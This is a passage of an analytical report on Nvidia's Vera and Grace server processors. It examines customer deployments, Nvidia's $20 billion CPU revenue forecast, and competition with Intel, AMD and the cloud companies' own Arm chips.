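SpaceXAI was still evaluating Vera when it received its server, and Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, called the chip only "a promising part of the ecosystem", so these first deliveries do not necessarily mean large orders. Oracle's plan for "hundreds of thousands" of Veras is much larger. If that means at least 200,000, they would have at least 17.6 million cores, but Nvidia did not say in its post how many would be in servers without GPUs.

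Oracle's customers have been able to rent standalone Veras since 28 October, so smaller companies can try their software on the chip without buying a server. Amazon's interest is more surprising because it already has its own Arm processor, Graviton. It may see Vera as a faster option for customers who need speed per core.

NVIDIA had named other early users in March. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, said it would adopt Vera. Redpanda reported that delays in its data-streaming software were up to 5.5 times lower on Vera than on other systems it had tested. Several supercomputing centres also planned to install the chip. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had tested six scientific programs on Vera and intended to use it in its Horizon system.

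In November Nvidia announced a second GPU-free rack, this one for scientific computing. According to NVIDIA (2026), it holds 192 Veras and about 300 TB of memory, and Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will offer the platform. The rack reuses the frame, power supply and cooling of the NVL72, which should make it easier to install in data centres that already have Nvidia's GPU racks.

### Meta's plans for 2027

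Meta's commitment to Vera-only servers is much less definite than Oracle's commitment to Vera. The February announcement mentioned only the potential for a large deployment in 2027, and the March launch release was no more specific.

Meta has ordered Vera chips in systems with GPUs. In The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, Buck lists Meta among the customers to which Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems. The expansion Meta agreed to in October could also consist of such systems. A large Vera-only deployment in 2027 remains possible, but none of these announcements includes a firm order for one.

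Vera looks suited to a wider range of Meta's work than Grace. Meta's 72-core Arm chip had little advantage over x86 on website code, which has more instructions than a core's caches can hold. Vera's larger caches and wider decoder should help with such code, and its larger memory would help with databases and caching services.

Vera is less certain to save Meta power. It is rated at 450 watts at its highest setting, and Tom's Hardware adds 50 watts for memory. A single Grace is rated at up to 250 watts including memory. Vera's maximum is therefore twice Grace's, but Vera was only 1.63 times as fast in Phoronix's May tests. If both chips drew their full rated power, Vera would do about a fifth less work per watt.

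The comparison could easily reverse in practice. Chips often draw less than their rating, and operators can set Vera's limit as low as 250 watts, where it would probably be more efficient. Data processing that depends on memory bandwidth could run more than twice as fast as on Grace. Meta's decision will probably depend more on its own power measurements for website code and data processing than on Nvidia's SPEC scores.

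## How many processors Nvidia sells, and for how much

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many CPUs it sells. Its quarterly results divide data-centre revenue by type of customer and do not list CPU revenue separately, so outsiders have to rely on a few figures that executives gave in 2026. Most of these combine standalone CPUs with the ones in GPU racks, and none covers Meta alone.

### Grace shipments

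NVIDIA (2026) reported on 31 May 2026 that it had shipped "nearly 2.5 million" Grace processors since the chip's introduction. Tom's Hardware later wrote that the company had disclosed "over 2.5 million" in May, but the press release is the more direct source. The total presumably covers every use of the chip, including the 36 in each NVL72 rack.

Ian Buck's July figure of "hundreds of thousands" counts standalone servers, which can have one or two Grace chips each. At the minimum of 200,000 servers, with two chips each:

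200,000 servers × 2 chips = 400,000 chips, or 16% of 2.5 million

The share changes a lot with both assumptions:

| Standalone servers shipped | Share of Grace chips, one per server | Share of Grace chips, two per server |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8% | 16% |
| 300,000 | 12% | 24% |
| 500,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 900,000 | 36% | 72% |

The values at the bottom right of the table are very unlikely. If 72% of Grace chips were in standalone servers, only 700,000 would be left for GPU systems, enough for 1.4 million GPUs at two per CPU. Nvidia's largest customers had each installed hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs by May, and older Grace Hopper systems used one CPU per GPU. The true share is probably between 8% and 25%.

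These percentages are also slightly too high, because Buck spoke about two months after Nvidia gave the total. One analyst's estimate suggests that Nvidia was shipping 4 million CPUs a year by then. At that rate, the total would have grown to a little over 3 million, and 400,000 chips would be about 13% of it.

Meta's share of the standalone servers is unknown and could be anywhere from a fairly small part to most of them. Even if the total is only 200,000, the supercomputers in Bristol and Barcelona account for less than half a percent, so nearly all the servers went to buyers that publish few details.

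Even if Meta bought all 400,000 chips, they would cost $2 billion at $5,000 each, an analysts' estimate of the price of the newer Vera. Meta was probably already spending about that much with Nvidia every month. If Ben Bajarin was right that the February deal was worth tens of billions of dollars, almost all of that money was very probably for GPUs and the equipment around them.

### What the $20 billion includes

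On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year", meaning fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. She said this would make Nvidia "the world-leading CPU supplier".

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether the $20 billion covered only standalone Vera CPUs or also those sold with Rubin GPUs. Jensen Huang answered that "the $20 billion is for standalone CPU". He repeated this after listing four uses for Vera: with Rubin GPUs, as a standalone CPU, in storage systems, and in systems for security and confidential computing.

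Many outlets repeated Huang's account. Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Become The Worlds Leading CPU Supplier* said the number was "just for the Standalone CPU". Others left out Grace. Channel Dive and heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* both reported that Nvidia expected $20 billion from Vera.

Kress contradicted Huang the next day. *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes her telling Yahoo Finance that standalone CPUs "along with our Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell together" could come to $20 billion. Nvidia later confirmed that the figure includes Grace and Vera chips in Superchips, NVL72 systems and standalone servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*.

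The broader definition is almost certainly right. It fits the word "total" in Kress's prepared remarks, which she used again in August. Huang's version would also require implausibly high sales. Nvidia delivered its first Vera servers in May and expected server makers to offer Vera systems from the autumn. At $5,000 a chip, $20 billion of standalone CPUs would mean selling 4 million chips within a few months, far more than all the Grace chips Nvidia had ever shipped.

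The difference also matters for Nvidia's forecast of $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between 2025 and 2027. Huang said on the May call that this forecast included no standalone Vera CPUs, and Futurum's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* described Vera as new revenue beyond the $1 trillion. But the forecast presumably already includes the CPUs in Nvidia's GPU racks, so only the standalone part of the $20 billion would be additional.

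### The price of a CPU inside a rack

How much of the bill for an NVL72 rack counts as CPU revenue depends on how Nvidia divides the price among the parts.

Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would charge hyperscalers about $5,000 for each Vera in a Vera Rubin rack, according to a leaked report cited by Tom's Hardware. The 36 CPUs would then account for $180,000 of the rack's price. If Nvidia instead charged $10,000 per CPU and took $2,500 off each GPU, its CPU revenue from the rack would double, though the customer would pay the same total.

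Huang said on the May call that the CPUs in Rubin systems were "properly priced". This is hard to check because customers cannot buy the rack without its CPUs, so they never have to decide what the CPUs are worth on their own. Standalone sales are a better test, because a company choosing a CPU for a GPU-free server can compare Vera with AMD's EPYC or Intel's Xeon and buy one of those instead if Vera costs too much. But Nvidia has not disclosed how much of its CPU revenue comes from standalone sales.

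Nvidia had a reason to show investors a large CPU business. Tom's Hardware reported that by July, Nvidia's market value had fallen by around $1 trillion from its peak earlier in the year, while investors favored CPU makers such as Intel. This is a reason to treat the $20 billion figure with more caution than a count of chips, though it isn't evidence that Nvidia shifted revenue from GPUs to CPUs.

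### Comparison with Intel and AMD

Dean McCarron, president of Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales, considered $20 billion realistic. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price, it works out as:

$20 billion ÷ $5,000 = 4 million CPUs

McCarron told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia was already on track to deliver nearly that many in fiscal 2027 for its GB300 (Grace Blackwell) and Rubin systems alone. Whether Nvidia reached $20 billion would depend on demand and "pricing/revenue allocation".

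The headline of the article says that Nvidia could "capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU market". Nvidia's Arm chips cannot have any share of the x86 market. The two-thirds comes from dividing Nvidia's expected $20 billion by the roughly $30 billion that the article gives as the size of the x86 market. To get Nvidia's share of sales, its own chips have to be in the total as well:

| | Nvidia, fiscal 2027 forecast | Intel and AMD, 2025 |
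|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs | 4 million | Nearly 20 million |
| Average price | About $5,000 | $1,125 (Intel), $1,325 (AMD) |
| Revenue | $20 billion | About $30 billion |
| Share of combined revenue | 40% | 60% |
| Share of combined units | 17% | 83% |

Nvidia's large share of revenue comes mainly from its price, which is about four times the x86 average. At Intel's and AMD's average prices, 4 million chips would bring in only $4.5 billion to $5.3 billion. Part of the gap is reasonable because the x86 averages include many chips with far fewer cores than Vera. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest reflects the CPU's value and how much reflects the way Nvidia divides the price of a rack among its components.

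Twenty million x86 chips at Mercury's average prices would be worth $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion, less than the $30 billion figure. The $30 billion figure may include types of server chip that Mercury's averages leave out, or it may be a loose estimate. With the smaller totals, Nvidia's share of combined revenue would be 43–47%.

The comparison also uses Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2027 but Intel's and AMD's sales for 2025. Intel's and AMD's sales rose in 2026, which reduces Nvidia's share. If the x86 market had grown to $40 billion, Nvidia's $20 billion would be a third of the combined total. The table also leaves out Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own Arm processors, so Nvidia's share of all server CPUs in use would be smaller than its share of those on sale.

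Kress's claim that Nvidia would become the leading CPU supplier is easier to defend, as long as it refers to revenue. In 2025, Intel's data-centre and AI division had revenue of $16.8 billion, and AMD's data-centre division had $16.6 billion. Neither company can have sold $20 billion of server CPUs that year, because both totals are below that and include other products. Nvidia would still be far behind by number of chips, since at least one of the two must have sold close to 10 million.

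Even at $20 billion, CPUs would make up just under 5% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which would total about $424 billion. The company reported $81.6 billion for the first quarter, $96.2 billion for the second and $115.8 billion for the third, and it expected about $130 billion for the fourth.

### The standalone part

Nvidia has not said how the $20 billion divides between racks and standalone servers. McCarron's estimate suggests that racks account for most of it, because they would already use nearly 4 million CPUs. But the split in dollars depends heavily on the price that Nvidia assigns to each CPU in a rack. If "nearly 4 million" means 3.6 million, for example, the standalone part would be:

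| Average price of a CPU in a rack | Revenue from 3.6 million rack CPUs | Left for standalone CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $18.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $4,000 | $14.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $3,000 | $10.8 billion | $9.2 billion |

In the bottom row, Nvidia would need to sell about 1.8 million standalone CPUs at $5,000 each. It probably could not ship that many in the year, because Vera arrived late and standalone Grace had taken several years to reach hundreds of thousands of servers. Standalone sales of a few billion dollars are more plausible. If rack CPUs average much less than $5,000, total CPU revenue will probably fall short of $20 billion.

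### Demand and actual sales

Kress gave the first figure for past CPU sales in August. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Grace's revenue over the previous twelve months exceeded $5 billion. She did not say whether this included the chips in GPU racks, but it probably did, since she spoke of Grace as a whole before turning to Vera "as a stand-alone product".

If so, the average price of a Grace chip was well below Morgan Stanley's estimate for Vera. Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million of them by the end of May, many recently. If it shipped 1.5 million to 2 million Grace chips in the twelve months that Kress described, they brought in about $2,500 to $3,300 each.

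This makes $20 billion in CPU revenue for fiscal 2027 look difficult to reach. Half of the fiscal year was over by the end of July, and Vera had barely begun to ship. CPU revenue for that half is unlikely to have exceeded the roughly $5 billion that Grace earned in a full year, so Nvidia would need about $15 billion in the second half.

The third quarter probably did not close much of that gap. Systems based on Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call. Most of that money was for GPUs and other equipment, though the figure is easy to confuse with the CPU forecast, especially in headlines such as *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Even if CPUs made up a tenth of it, they brought in only about $2 billion. A tenth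 is a generous assumption, because at $5,000 per CPU, a whole rack would sell for only $1.8 million, or $25,000 per GPU including the rest of the rack.

Nvidia also sold Grace Blackwell racks and some standalone Veras in that quarter. Even so, it would have to earn most of the remaining revenue between November and January. McCarron had expected sales to be "heavily weighted" towards the end of the fiscal year, so a late increase would not be surprising, but it would have to be very large.

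In May, Kress had spoken of revenue, but in August she said Nvidia continued to see "demand for approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs". Demand becomes revenue only when Nvidia delivers the chips, and according to the summary of the November call, demand for CPUs far exceeded supply. Nvidia will therefore probably record less than $20 billion of CPU revenue in fiscal 2027, with some orders moving into the following year. This conclusion would be weaker if the $5 billion for Grace excluded the chips in racks.

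Nvidia's claim about its rank also became more modest. In May, Kress said the company would be "the world-leading CPU supplier". In August, she called it "one of the world's leading server CPU suppliers", even though she now expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

In November, Nvidia repeated its forecast that CPU revenue would more than double in fiscal 2028, citing demand for Vera from customers including Meta, according to AlphaSense. That would mean more than $40 billion if fiscal 2027 revenue from CPUs reached $20 billion, or more than $24 billion if it reached only $12 billion. Nvidia expected its total revenue to grow by about 75% that year, so even a doubling from $20 billion would leave CPUs at 5% to 6% of its revenue.

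Part of this growth will come from CPUs sold with GPUs. Amazon Web Services, for example, agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028, together with Vera CPUs, some of them standalone. If all 2 million GPUs were in NVL72 racks, they would come with a million CPUs, worth $5 billion at $5,000 each, not counting the standalone ones.

### Nvidia's $200 billion market estimate

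Kress also said in May that Vera opened a $200 billion market for Nvidia. This is an estimate of the total addressable market, the revenue Nvidia would earn if it made every sale in that market, not a sales forecast. She called it "a market we have never addressed before", but Nvidia had already sold standalone Grace servers.

The estimate is nearly seven times the x86 server market that Tom's Hardware described. Nvidia did not explain on the call how it calculated the number or which year it applied to. Tom's Hardware called the estimate "rather rosy" and reported that others in the industry expected about $120 billion by 2030, though some recent estimates had reached $170 billion. In April, Morgan Stanley estimated that AI agents could add up to $60 billion to the data-centre CPU market.

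One argument for a much larger market is that agents need more CPUs per GPU. According to Tom's Hardware, some data centres are moving from as many as eight GPUs per CPU towards one. An NVL72 rack has two GPUs per CPU, so the 4 million CPUs that Nvidia might ship in racks in a year would support 8 million GPUs. Matching every GPU with a CPU would take another 4 million CPUs, which would cost $20 billion at $5,000 each. That would be a big increase for Nvidia, but reaching $200 billion a year would also require far more GPUs, much higher CPU prices or a lot of CPU work unrelated to Nvidia's GPUs.

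On the May call, Huang based his argument on the number of agents. He estimated that there were a few hundred thousand at the time and expected a few billion eventually, each using software tools much as a person uses a PC. Giving 3 billion agents a Vera core each would take about 34 million chips, which would cost $170 billion at $5,000 per chip. That is close to Nvidia's estimate, although operators would buy the chips over several years.

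The result depends mostly on whether each agent needs its own core. Amazon's agents spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the AI model. If all 3 billion agents waited that much and could share cores perfectly, they would need only $15 billion to $44 billion of CPUs. The actual cost would be higher, because real systems need spare cores for busy periods and some agents run heavier programs than Amazon's did.

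## Intel and AMD in the server market after the deal

Intel and AMD both sold more server CPUs in 2026 than in 2025, and they earned more from each one. Customers wanted more chips than the two companies could make, so an order for Nvidia CPUs did not leave either with unsold stock. Intel lost market share during the year, mainly to AMD.

### Revenue and prices

AMD's data-centre revenue was $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *AMD EPYC dominates the server market with a record 46.2% revenue share*. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that it had reached $8.5 billion by the third quarter, 97% more than a year earlier. AMD (2026) had forecast total company revenue of about $11.2 billion for the second quarter. Data centres brought in 56% of the company's revenue in the first quarter and 64% in the third, so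 the forecast implies data-centre revenue of roughly $6.3 billion to $7.2 billion in the second.

These totals include AMD's GPUs, but EPYC sales also grew quickly. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled in the third quarter.

*Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's Data Center Group increased revenue by 59% in the second quarter, a record for the division. Intel's data-centre revenue averaged $4.2 billion a quarter in 2025, so the new figure was probably between $6 billion and $7 billion. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) gives a projection of $27.1 billion for all of 2026, 61% more than in 2025.

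That projection makes it harder for Nvidia to fulfil Colette Kress's May prediction that it would become the leading CPU supplier. Nvidia's forecast $20 billion would exceed Intel's CPU revenue only if more than $7 billion of Intel's data-centre revenue came from other products.

Much of Intel's growth came from higher revenue per chip. Mercury Research found that x86 server shipments rose by nearly 20% in the year to the second quarter, while Intel's share fell from 72.8% to 65.5%. Intel's own shipments therefore grew by about 8%:

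1.20 × 65.5 ÷ 72.8 = 1.08

Intel's revenue rose 59% while it sold 8% more chips, so its revenue per chip rose nearly 50%. Higher prices probably explain part of this, since Intel had raised its server prices in China by more than 10% by February. The rest could come from selling more of its expensive models, or from the division's other products.

The same calculation for AMD's third quarter gives about 53% more chips. If its server sales doubled, its revenue per chip rose by about 30%.

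### What each market share counts

Reports put AMD's share of the server market anywhere from a third to nearly half, and Arm's from 13% to 45%. The figures differ because they count different things. Mercury Research compiled the first four in this table, and the market research firm IDC supplied the data for the last:

| What the share covers | Quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of x86 server CPUs | Third | AMD 35.5%, Intel 64.5% |
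| Number of EPYC and Xeon SP chips only | Second | AMD 46.4%, Intel 53.6% |
| Revenue from x86 server CPUs | First | AMD 46.2%, Intel 53.8% |
| Number of server CPUs, including Arm | First | Arm 13.2% |
| Revenue from whole servers | First | Arm over 45% |

The number of x86 chips is the best measure for following AMD and Intel over time. Just before the Meta deal, in the fourth quarter of 2025, Intel had 71.2%, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*, which left 28.8% for AMD. AMD's share then rose to 33.2% in the first quarter of 2026, 34.5% in the second and 35.5% in the third. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reported the latest figure. Jon Peddie Research, a second tracking firm, put AMD's third-quarter share slightly lower, at 34.1%, in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026).

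Intel's total includes chips for networking and storage equipment, while AMD counts its own such chips elsewhere. According to Mercury's Dean McCarron, quoted in Lilly (2026), *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*, AMD's second-quarter share rises from 34.5% to 46.4% when the comparison covers only the two companies' main server processors, EPYC and Xeon SP. The difference implies that about two in five of the Intel chips in the broader count are not Xeon SPs. AMD is therefore nearly level with Intel in the processors that might compete with Grace or Vera.

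AMD earns more per x86 server chip than Intel, so its share of revenue is higher than its share of units. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026) attributes this to the popularity of AMD's models with many cores. Intel's cheaper networking and storage chips probably widen the gap. AMD's 46.2% revenue share excludes Arm chips, although TweakTown described it as nearly half of all spending on server CPUs.

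Techzine reported Mercury's figure of 13.2% for Arm's share of server units in Q1 2026 and said that shipments of Arm server chips had nearly doubled in a year, largely because of the Grace chips in NVL72 racks. WhatPSU's *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026*, a weaker source, gives 17.7% for the same quarter and also credits Mercury. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* expected Arm to pass 20% for the first time in 2026.

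Semiconductor Engineering estimated Arm's 2025 share of the server market at about 15%, partly by assuming that Nvidia shipped 2.5 million Grace chips that year. That shipment figure is almost certainly too high, because Nvidia had shipped slightly fewer than 2.5 million in total by May 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (2026) explains that IDC counts the full price of each server when it measures revenue. An NVL72 rack can cost $6.5 million, all of which counts as Arm revenue because the rack's 36 CPUs are Arm chips. At $5,000 each, those CPUs would account for less than 3% of the price.

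IDC's data look very different without the AI servers. Servers with non-x86 processors brought in $58.7 billion in the first quarter, but $53.0 billion of that came from AI systems, according to IDC (2026):

| Server revenue, first quarter of 2026 | x86 | Not x86 |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | $34.6 billion | $53.0 billion |
| All other servers | $29.3 billion | $5.7 billion |

x86 machines thus had about 84% of the revenue outside AI. Arm had less than the remaining 16%, because that also includes IBM's mainframes and Power systems.

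### Whether Nvidia took sales from them

The best evidence that Arm chips took growth away from Intel comes from the first quarter. Intel's server shipments were about the same as a year earlier, while AMD's rose strongly, according to HotHardware. If the two companies had shipped 100 server CPUs in early 2025, 73 from Intel and 27 from AMD, AMD would have had to ship about 36 a year later to reach a 33.2% share with Intel's shipments unchanged. Arm's 13.2% share would then be about 17 chips, roughly twice as many as a year earlier. Of about 17 additional chips, AMD would have supplied 9, the Arm suppliers 8 and Intel none.

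Nvidia made only some of those Arm chips, and Intel was short of supply at the time. IDC blamed shortages, rather than weak demand, for that quarter's 2.9% fall in x86 server revenue. Customers may have bought Arm chips instead of ordering from Intel, but Intel could not have delivered many more chips.

Intel's shipments grew again once it could make more chips. In the third quarter, x86 server shipments were 20% higher than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. Combined with Mercury's market shares, that implies Intel shipped about 7% more chips and AMD about 53% more. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million x86 server CPUs, up from 6.59 million, and reported that demand still exceeded supply.

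Nvidia's standalone CPUs are too few to have had much effect on these totals. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 Grace chips in standalone servers by July, and each had replaced one x86 chip, the total loss over several years would equal about 5% of a single quarter's x86 shipments.

Intel and AMD probably lost more sales to GPU racks. McCarron estimates 4 million Nvidia CPUs a year, which would be enough for about 8 million GPUs in NVL72 racks. In older servers, one x86 CPU could serve as many as eight GPUs, so the same GPUs might have needed only 1 million x86 chips, or 2 million with four GPUs per CPU. At the third-quarter rate, Intel and AMD sell about 32 million server CPUs a year, so the loss would be 3% to 6% of their shipments. The share of revenue would be higher, because GPU servers tend to use expensive CPUs.

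### The case that Nvidia will take the market

Nvidia's main advantage is that it already sells to nearly every company building large AI data centres, and its racks come with its own CPUs. These CPUs were already affecting the market in 2025, when Mercury credited Grace chips in GPU systems with helping to raise Arm's share of all CPUs, including those in PCs, above 10% for the first time (CRN, *‘Surge’ In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate*).

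x86 chips have only a small role in such systems. Semiconductor Engineering cites an industry expert's estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 5 to 10 racks of x86 servers to manage it. With 42 servers per rack and one or two CPUs per server, that is 210 to 840 x86 chips, compared with 50,000 Graces.

A customer that runs those racks has to make at least some of its software work on Arm. Its engineers learn to operate Arm machines, and each further program is easier to move, so buying Grace or Vera without GPUs is a much smaller step. Meta adapted its AI software to the Arm chips in its GPU racks and also deployed Grace in ordinary servers. Oracle, which also buys Nvidia's GPUs, now rents out standalone Vera processors.

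Intel and AMD could lose customers and still report strong sales, because a supplier can sell every chip it makes during a shortage. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's aim as winning share in an expanding market before AMD and Intel can. If Nvidia succeeds, Intel and AMD could keep all their current business but miss most of the market's growth.

### The case that x86 will hold

Vera's design supports the other reading. Ian Buck said that Nvidia's choice of fewer, faster cores disadvantages "legacy" workloads. Most existing servers run these workloads, and companies will keep replacing those servers as they age, often with new x86 machines that run the same software unchanged.

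Intel and AMD are also benefiting from the new demand. Su said that cloud companies added a lot of EPYC capacity for AI agents in the third quarter, and called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". As an AMD executive, Su has a commercial interest in saying this, but Jon Peddie Research also credited agents with supporting the growth of x86 server sales. TrendForce likewise expected Intel and AMD to benefit as Arm gained share.

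Analysts disagree about how much new CPU demand there will be. TrendForce reported a move towards one CPU per GPU, but Jon Peddie Research found that the number of GPUs per CPU in cloud inference had increased. The two firms may be counting different machines, but the conflict is a reason for caution about forecasts that depend on rapid growth in CPUs per GPU.

Long contracts should protect some x86 sales after the shortage. Intel said it had signed ten long-term supply agreements for CPUs, including one with Google. Google has shown that it can move its software to its own Arm processor, but it still wanted a guaranteed supply of Intel's chips. Semiconductor Engineering predicted that x86 would keep the majority of server units until at least 2030.

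The evidence for 2026 better supports the case for x86. Inside GPU servers, Nvidia took a valuable but fairly small part of Intel's and AMD's business, and both companies still grew. The case for Nvidia is mainly a prediction about the years after the shortage, and one year of strong x86 sales can't rule it out.

### Amazon and Google as rivals

Intel and AMD may not be the competitors that matter most to Nvidia. In *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD*, Liang (2026) argued that Vera's real targets include cloud companies that design their own CPUs, such as Amazon and Google. In a second article, *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, Liang (2026) concluded that Nvidia could challenge Intel and AMD only if cloud companies adopted Vera on a large scale.

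Companies that have their own Arm chips, such as Amazon, are difficult customers for an outside seller of Arm CPUs. They have already moved much of their software to Arm, which removes the usual obstacle, but they did so to use their own chips. Amazon's Graviton also doesn't have to earn a profit for an outside supplier, so Nvidia's Vera has to be clearly better at some kind of work to justify its price.

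Amazon also competes with Nvidia inside AI servers. According to Arm, Graviton chips serve as the host CPUs in Amazon's Trainium3 systems, on the same boards as Amazon's own AI accelerators. When Amazon installs one of these systems instead of an Nvidia rack, Nvidia loses the sale of both the GPUs and the CPUs.

Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026) forecasts that this pattern will spread. Its 90% figure is for 2029 and covers only servers built around custom AI chips, where x86 hosts have been common. OpenAI is an exception so far, having picked AMD's current EPYC generation, Turin, as the host for its first custom accelerators.

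Meta's orders support Liang's argument. Meta rented tens of millions of Graviton CPU cores from Amazon for AI agents, the work for which Nvidia promotes Vera. But Amazon is working with Nvidia to offer Vera to its cloud customers, so Graviton and Vera can coexist in one company's data centres.

The growth of Arm servers does not depend on Nvidia alone. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) forecasts 4.89 million servers of all kinds for the fourth quarter, 5.5% more than in the third, with Arm servers growing fastest despite a shortage of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. This suggests that the cloud companies' own processors are contributing much of the Arm growth.

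### AMD's Venice and Intel's Xeons

AMD began selling Venice, its sixth-generation EPYC, in the third quarter of 2026. The chip uses AMD's new Zen 6 cores and a 2-nanometre process, and one of its main uses is in AMD's Helios GPU racks, according to TechSpot. Su told analysts that the first servers from other manufacturers would arrive in the fourth quarter and that cloud customers would be able to rent Venice in early 2027. Server makers had committed to more than 240 designs, 20% more than for Turin.

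AMD has also copied Nvidia's idea of a rack without GPUs. Its Helion rack holds up to 144 Venice chips and runs nearly 74,000 threads. With two threads per core, that works out to 256 cores per chip, the largest version of Venice. The table compares it with Nvidia's Vera rack, using each chip's maximum memory speed:

| | AMD Helion | Nvidia Vera rack |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 144 | 256 |
| Cores | 36,864 | 22,528 |
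| Threads | 73,728 | 45,056 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 236 TB/s | 315 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 6.4 GB/s | 14 GB/s |

An operator giving each agent its own core could run 64% more agents on the Helion rack than on the Vera rack. The Vera rack has a third more total memory bandwidth, which would help with data processing. The comparison leaves out price and power consumption, and power could easily determine which rack a company like Meta chooses.

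AMD's claims about Venice's speed should be treated with the same caution as Nvidia's about Vera. When Nvidia published Vera's test results in July, an AMD executive was "very happy" with them and added, "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers" (Roach, 2026, *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia’s Vera performance results*). The executive was presumably referring to Venice. Tom's Hardware noted that month that AMD had so far extrapolated Venice's performance, whereas Nvidia had at least run the programs on Vera.

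Intel's current server chips, the Xeon 6 family, sold well even though Vera was 1.55 times as fast as a 128-core Xeon in Phoronix's May tests. Intel described Xeon 6 as one of the fastest-growing products in its history. During a shortage, customers buy what they can get, and many need a chip that runs their existing software.

Intel's next designs are Clearwater Forest, which has many small, efficient cores, and Diamond Rapids, which has larger, faster ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected both to launch in 2026. Vera will therefore have to compete with these chips and Venice, all of which are newer than those in most of the published tests.

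### Why Nvidia still needs x86

Nvidia also depends on Intel's and AMD's processors to sell some of its GPUs. Every GPU server needs a host CPU, which starts the machine, runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs. A customer whose software requires x86 cannot use Grace or Vera as the host, and Nvidia would lose the GPU sale if it offered no alternative.

Oracle is one of Vera's largest announced customers and plans to use hundreds of thousands of the chips, but it will not pair all its Nvidia GPUs with them. Roach reported in October that Oracle planned to expand its clusters with Rubin GPUs attached to servers with two Xeon 6 chips. Oracle rents its machines to many kinds of customer, and some of them probably want to keep their x86 software. The shortage of Vera Rubin systems may also have influenced the decision.

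An x86 host normally connects to GPUs over PCIe, which is much slower than the direct link between Nvidia's Vera CPU and Rubin GPU. The slower connection is a disadvantage mainly when a model does not fit in GPU memory.

In September 2025, Nvidia and Intel agreed to develop x86 chips that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. According to XPU.pub, future Xeons with NVLink will let Nvidia serve GPU customers who need an x86 host.

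The agreement could reduce Vera's sales, since a faster link is one of the best reasons to choose Vera as a host. But Nvidia earns far more from GPUs than from CPUs. If a Vera costs $5,000 and serves two GPUs that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, Nvidia can easily justify giving up the CPU sale to keep the GPU order.

AMD may have more to lose than Intel because its EPYC chips have no NVLink. A customer who wants both x86 and a fast connection to Nvidia's GPUs would therefore have a reason to choose Intel. AMD's answer is to sell complete racks that pair EPYC with its own GPUs and so don't need NVLink.

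### Companies with x86 standards

Switching to Arm is harder outside the hyperscalers. Unlike Google or Meta, a bank or a manufacturer buys much of its software from other companies and has to wait for each of them to offer and support an Arm version, and a single program without one can keep a whole system on x86.

Running both x86 and Arm servers also complicates daily operations. Many businesses divide their servers into virtual machines, which they can move from one server to another while the programs keep running. They cannot do this between x86 and Arm, because the virtual machine's memory contains instructions that the other processor cannot run. A company that adds 20 Arm servers to 500 x86 ones therefore has to maintain separate software and spare capacity for the 20.

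C.R. Howdyshell, the chief executive of Advizex, which installs Nvidia's systems for businesses, described the same reluctance to CRN in December 2026. Most of these businesses set standards and "live by the standards", Howdyshell said, and many are still new to Arm. Howdyshell expected Vera to be "a heavier lift initially". Better performance, price or availability could win over some customers, but Howdyshell suspected these would be companies that want to be seen as early adopters. Because Advizex sells Nvidia's products, Howdyshell has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

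Nvidia is trying to enter this market with the Vera RTX Pro server, which it announced on 1 December. The machine combines Vera with two or eight of Nvidia's RTX Pro GPUs in a standard server case. It is air-cooled and uses much less power than an NVL72, so a company can install it in an ordinary server room. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others plan to sell versions from the first half of 2027.

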